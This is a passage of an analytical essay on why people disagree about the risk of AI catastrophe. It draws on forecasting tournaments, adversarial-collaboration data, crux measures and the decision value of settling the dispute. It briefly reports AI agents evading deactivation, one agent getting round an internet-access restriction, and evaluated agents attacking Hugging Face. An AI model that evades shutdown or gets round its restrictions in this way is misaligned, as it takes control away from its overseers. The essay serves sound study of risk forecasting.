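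The theory of metalinguistic negotiation has critics. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that genuine disputes about values and negotiations over words can each occur without the other. A and B might disagree about how bad machine control would be even if they used every word the same way. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some disputes about values are negotiations of this kind, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they base the best use of a word on the social role it already has. People could make the same mistake with "unsafe". If they know that the word will stop a launch, they may decide whether they want the launch and then what the word means, when they ought to work out how much danger is acceptable first.

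### Is an idle disagreement worth having?

Suppose that A and B have removed every troublesome word and still disagree, but can find no choice that depends on the answer. Their dispute may still be worth continuing. Peirce thought that pretended hesitation plays a great part in science, such as his own when, bored in a railway station, he compared routes he never expected to take. But he had little patience with what he called "the very debauchery of thought", the habit of arguing for pleasure and being annoyed when anyone settles the question.

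Many people value knowing the truth whether or not they can use it. Astronomers want to know how the universe will end, though nobody expects to do anything about it. Whether humanity will probably survive the coming decades is surely at least as interesting. Chalmers allows that true beliefs about the world can have significant value of their own. But he thinks it would be fetishistic for someone who knows every other fact about Pluto to put much value on knowing whether it is really a planet. So curiosity can justify a factual disagreement that affects no decision, but not a merely verbal one.

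A disagreement that makes no difference now can also come to matter later. Chalmers notes that the exact position of one particle would normally be pointless to argue about, but it could matter if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on it. The disagreement between A and B would matter if the safeguard's price fell from 10% of the loss to 2%. If there is a one-in-five chance of such a fall, having the answer in advance is worth about 0.16% of the loss to the official who gives A and B equal weight, provided that it would otherwise come too late. Research on the risk could easily take longer than the price of monitoring software takes to change.

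People also use a belief like A's in more than one decision. It might affect whether a student goes into AI safety, how much a couple saves for retirement and which warnings an engineer takes seriously. These effects may each be small, and someone who looks only at one vote or one budget will miss them.

Blame and trust also depend on who was right, even when it is too late to choose differently. An executive who launches a system when the evidence points to a 60% chance of catastrophe does something much worse than if it pointed to 5%, though both are very serious. Her blame depends on what she had reason to believe at the time, so a lucky outcome doesn't excuse her. Trust does depend on outcomes, because people learn from them whose advice to follow next time, but a single outcome is limited evidence. If A's worst fears came true, nobody would be left to blame or trust anyone. If people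 came through an unsafe deployment, there would still be a 30% chance that A had been right.

The best reply to this is that attention is scarce. In the 2023 debate, Mitchell argued that even discussing existential risk was a dangerous distraction from present harms such as misinformation and bias. The commentator on the debate objected that, by this logic, climate change is a distraction from obesity, and so on forever. A reader answered that setting priorities is extremely important, because a government could spend billions rescuing one man from Mars while neglecting far better uses of the money. The commentator agreed that people have to choose between causes, but added that choosing carefully requires knowing whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is nearer to 10% or to one in an enormous number. Anyone who argues from scarce attention therefore can't assume that the risk is small.

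The objection that debate takes time from other work has more force when the disagreement really is idle. Every hour that a safety team spends debating whether the risk is 60% or 5% is an hour it doesn't spend on inspections that both A and B want. An answer that might become useful one day has to be weighed against work that is useful now, and curiosity is a weak reason to spend public money. But how much the lost time matters depends on whose time it is. A few forecasters can keep working on the question without holding anyone else up. A minister with one free hour before a vote should spend it on something that could change her vote.

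## Can the disagreement be settled, and is it worth the effort?

A minister can't settle the dispute between A and B in an hour, but she could pay other people to try. The Forecasting Research Institute has made two serious attempts. The first, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mentioned earlier, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The two groups finished far apart. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. On extinction, the two medians differed by a factor of eight.

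Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Others doubted that the tournament had recruited the right experts. If these critics were right, a longer discussion between better-prepared people should bring the two sides closer to agreement.

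### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and say in advance what evidence would change their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal Risk Analysis published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

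They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls, in which each had to summarize the other's view.

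The study's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. This definition is narrower than A's and B's because it excludes a future in which people live on under machine control.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
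| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of the small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. A fourth moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and so may not have changed their estimate by A's and B's definition.

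Asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant gave a probability of 32% and the median sceptic gave 1%, so disagreement over whether a few people would survive doesn't explain the gap either.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had said for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that the groups understood each other. The evidence isn't stronger because some participants still complained that the other side had misread them, and because people can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing.

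Stalemate is common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in various fields who had taken part in one whether anybody's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. People in the last group often said they now knew when each side's theory held, which is useful even if nobody concedes.

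### How far would an answer move someone?

The project's other aim was to find cruxes, meaning questions about the near future whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The team turned the most promising into forecasting questions and asked each participant how likely a "yes" was and how they would estimate the risk if the answer were "yes".

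Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate their measure of how much an answer should change one person's estimate with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. She will raise her estimate to 28% if that happens and must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to her present one.

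The next step is to measure her uncertainty, on a scale where a 50% forecast scores 1 and a certain one scores 0. For a forecast p, the score is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Alice's uncertainty score is now 0.722. A "yes" would raise it to 0.855, because 28% is closer to an even chance, and a "no" would lower it to 0.627. Weighting these two scores by how likely she thinks each answer is gives an average of 0.707, so she expects the answer to remove about 2% of her uncertainty. That is a good question by the study's standards. When the team picked the best question for each person, the median reduction was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

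A person with a very low forecast must expect most evidence to leave it very low. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. So a sceptic who says that probably nothing in the next few years will change their mind much isn't necessarily being stubborn.

### How far would it close the gap?

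The study measures convergence by comparing two people. Its best question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The pair in the middle of the ranking on this question were Blake and Yael (all participants appear under invented names).

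| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two people are 22.7 percentage points apart, and the best question in the study would close that gap by about one point on average. A "yes" would widen it to 30.3 points and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. To average these, the study uses a 22.2% probability of "yes" for both people, which it gets from the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then 21.7 points.

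The published figure is slightly different, 21.48 points, because the study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. It adds up how much each person would gain, under a logarithmic scoring rule, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. This sum equals the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. For Blake and Yael, it is 1.64 now, 2.31 after a "yes" and 1.33 after a "no". The weighted average of the last two values is about 5.3% below the present one, and reducing 22.7 points by that percentage gives the published figure.

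Even the one-point narrowing depends on using the pooled probability. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she can't expect her forecast to fall on average and Blake's hardly moves. With Blake's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9 points. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from Blake's expectation that events will prove Yael wrong, with Yael's view given half the weight.

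Answering some questions would widen the disagreement between people. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their p(doom) had halved. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if at least three did, or to 33.8% otherwise. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. By the study's measure, this question would widen their disagreement by about 10%.

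Among the questions due by 2030, it was also the most informative for the concerned group as a whole. For the sceptics, the most informative was whether the median superforecaster would reach 5% by then. So up to 2030, each side would learn most from seeing the people it already trusts change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would be a sign of surprising new evidence, though deference to one's own circle may play a part. Either way, it makes it less likely that a respected panel could settle the matter for both sides.

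Several popular topics were poor cruxes. Whether the American economy grows by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government requires companies to test AI before deployment, made no difference to the median person in either group. Whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 was more informative to the concerned group than any question that would resolve by 2030, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten would raise their estimates of the risk, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Some took such growth as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that the AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

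### A change of belief is not yet a better choice

The study calls its measure for one person "value of information". So far, that term has meant the expected gain from choosing after learning something. The study's measure is different because it doesn't involve any choice.

Suppose Yael is deciding whether to buy the safeguard, which removes a tenth of the risk and costs 2% of the loss from a catastrophe. It is worth buying if she puts the total risk above 20%, and her current estimate is 22.9%, so she buys it. If METR's answer is "yes", she still buys it. If the answer is "no", her estimate drops to 19.4% and she declines, which saves her 0.06% of the loss. Averaged over both possible answers, finding out is worth about 0.04% of the loss to her. It is worth nothing to Blake, who declines the safeguard in every case. If the safeguard cost only 1% of the loss, Yael would buy it whatever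 the answer, so finding out would be worth nothing to her either, even though it would change her beliefs just as much.

The logarithmic scale can also mislead funders. Rosenberg and colleagues think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. This makes sense for tracking how far a sceptic has moved, but the second change adds more to the value of a safeguard. If a safeguard removes a tenth of the risk, the change from 0.1% to 0.2% raises its value by 0.01% of the loss, while the change from 15% to 18% raises it by 0.3%.

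A question can score zero and still matter a great deal to somebody. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the files that accompany the study, a forecaster called Eve puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 3% whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. Knowing the answer wouldn't change her estimate, but it would be useful to a hospital deciding how much to spend on its computer defences.

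One of the sceptics denied that policy depended on the gap, writing that the response to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies should be the same as the response to a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". That holds for measures that would be worthwhile even at 1%, but the two groups would disagree about the rest.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer when the team asked about a longer period and a broader set of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale, all because of AI. The medians for at least one of them were:

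| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| The whole thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the periods don't add up to the total.)

The main lesson of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) is that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. This fairly corrects the idea that sceptics think AI is harmless. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

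But the two totals cover different disasters. The concerned group gave a median of 12% to AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher figure than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, to a large drop in wellbeing caused by people misusing AI. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a century of misery shouldn't treat 30% and 40% as nearly the same forecast.

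The timing of the danger matters even to people who agree that it is serious. Someone who expects it around 2045 has reason to accept a costly delay now. Someone who expects it centuries later can prefer to leave the expensive precautions to people who will know what the systems are like. If a government discounts future losses by 1% a year, a loss in 2450 counts for about 1.5% of the same loss today. A government that doesn't discount would care equally about both, but it would still have to decide whether restricting this decade's systems would help prevent a catastrophe four hundred years away.

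So the agreement gives both groups a reason to support work with lasting benefits, such as training experts and building institutions that can respond. It does little to settle the argument about the next launch. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and many participants stressed that they weren't claiming to have one.

### Who has been right so far?

A and B could also wait and trust whoever forecasts the near future better. The tournament provides a first test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

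| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts, who were more worried about AI, clearly did better here. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and the experts were more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

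The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So, at least for now, we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whether to believe A or B. The test is weak, because only a handful of the questions were about AI and none were about whether AI systems were dangerous. The sceptics' errors about speed don't refute their main argument that killing everyone is hard and that people would respond to warnings. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic would have put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and at 0.10% if it didn't.

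The cruxes from that study will take longer to settle. All but one run until 2030, and the question about 15% growth runs until 2070. A crux can resolve "yes" before its deadline, though, and one may already have. That crux is whether developers would disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own or getting round its developers' restrictions. OpenAI came close to this in September 2026, when it stopped a training run because an agent had got round a restriction on its internet access. Whether this counts depends on the cost of the system and on whether stopping a run amounts to disabling it. If it counts, the forecasts from 2023 imply a median risk of 30% for the concerned group and 0.2% for the sceptics, so the two sides would be no closer.

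Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this kind of ambiguity. When two people are asked to imagine that an AI "resists being shut down", the worried one may picture a system fighting off governments, while the sceptic may picture a system that meets the definition on a technicality. They then make different forecasts about different events.

The participants' forecasts in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* stop in May 2023. Other people have changed their published estimates, including Carlsmith and Greenblatt, who both raised theirs. The median in the AI Impacts survey also rose, but the two medians come from two samples of researchers, so the rise doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds.

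### Looking for a question that would change both minds

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American organization that runs workshops on reasoning, popularized a method called double crux for disagreements like this one. Each person lists the beliefs that would change their conclusion if they turned out to be false. They compare lists until they find a belief that one holds, the other rejects, and both conclusions depend on. Then they drop the original argument and investigate that belief.

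The crux for A and B might be whether operators can reliably turn off an AI system that misbehaves. If learning that they can would lower A's estimate of the probability of doom from 60% to 10%, and learning that they can't would raise B's from 5% to 50%, A and B have found a double crux. They can then stop arguing about doom and study off switches, which are much easier to test by experiment.

Often no single belief would settle the disagreement, because people hold a view for several reasons at once. Suppose A sees four independent routes to catastrophe, each with about a 20% chance. If A rules out one of them, A's estimate falls only from 60% to 50%. Suppose B thinks a catastrophe needs four things to go wrong, each with about a 47% chance. If B learns that one of them is certain, B's estimate rises only from 5% to 11%. Although each has learned something important, they are still 39 points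 apart.

The participants in the 2023 study argued in much this way. Sceptics said extinction requires many separate failures, while the concerned group said survival requires many things to go right. If both groups actually reason this way, no single discovery is likely to bring them to agree.

There is little evidence that double crux works. Most of it comes from people who teach or practise the method, and they may remember their successes better than their failures. The 2023 study wasn't designed to test double crux, but its moderated calls came close to using it, since pairs spent about 35 hours summarizing each other's views and searching for cruxes. They learned where they differed. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, and the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. But the only leading crux the two groups shared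 was hearing that people they trusted had changed their minds.

### Evidence that comes too late

Trying to settle the disagreement would take little effort compared with what an answer could be worth. Suppose the programme described earlier, which removes a tenth of the risk, costs $5,000 per American a year. It would be worth $27,000 per person a year if A is right and $2,250 if B is. An official who gives A and B equal weight would buy it, wasting $2,750 per person a year if B is right. Since she gives B a 50% chance of being right, finding out first would save an average of $1,375 per person a year, or nearly $470 billion nationally. The 22 participants spent very roughly 1,200 hours in total. A similar project with one chance in 100,000 of settling the question would still be worth several million dollars a year, provided that the official gets the answer before she has to choose and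 acts on it.

That last condition is the difficult one. The METR question could resolve "yes" on any day, but it can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030. Most of the convergence expected in the study would come from a "no", which would make people like Yael less worried, so it would come only then. The evidence that would move the sceptics most is AI systems killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, which would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. By then it would be too late to hold back the systems responsible.

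An answer that arrives after deployment can't guide the decision to deploy. Settling the dispute was worth 0.775% of the loss to the official considering the safeguard at the 2% price. If she has to install it before deployment, and there is a 60% chance that the answer comes too late, that value drops to 0.31%. Companies deploy many systems, so evidence from one launch can still improve the next, as long as the first didn't cause the catastrophe.

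Testing a system before its release avoids some of the delay, but the test itself can be dangerous because it involves running the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation. Developers can reduce this danger by starting with weaker systems and stricter isolation, but they then learn less about how the finished product will behave after release.

A and B can at least agree in advance on what a test result would mean. They might agree that a company must halt a launch if an evaluator finds that the system can copy itself and evade deactivation, and write down exactly what counts as evading it. B could sign because B thinks the system will probably pass, and A because A thinks it will probably fail. If they wait until the result is in, B will find it harder to accept that a failure is more than a technicality, and the company will have a product waiting to launch.
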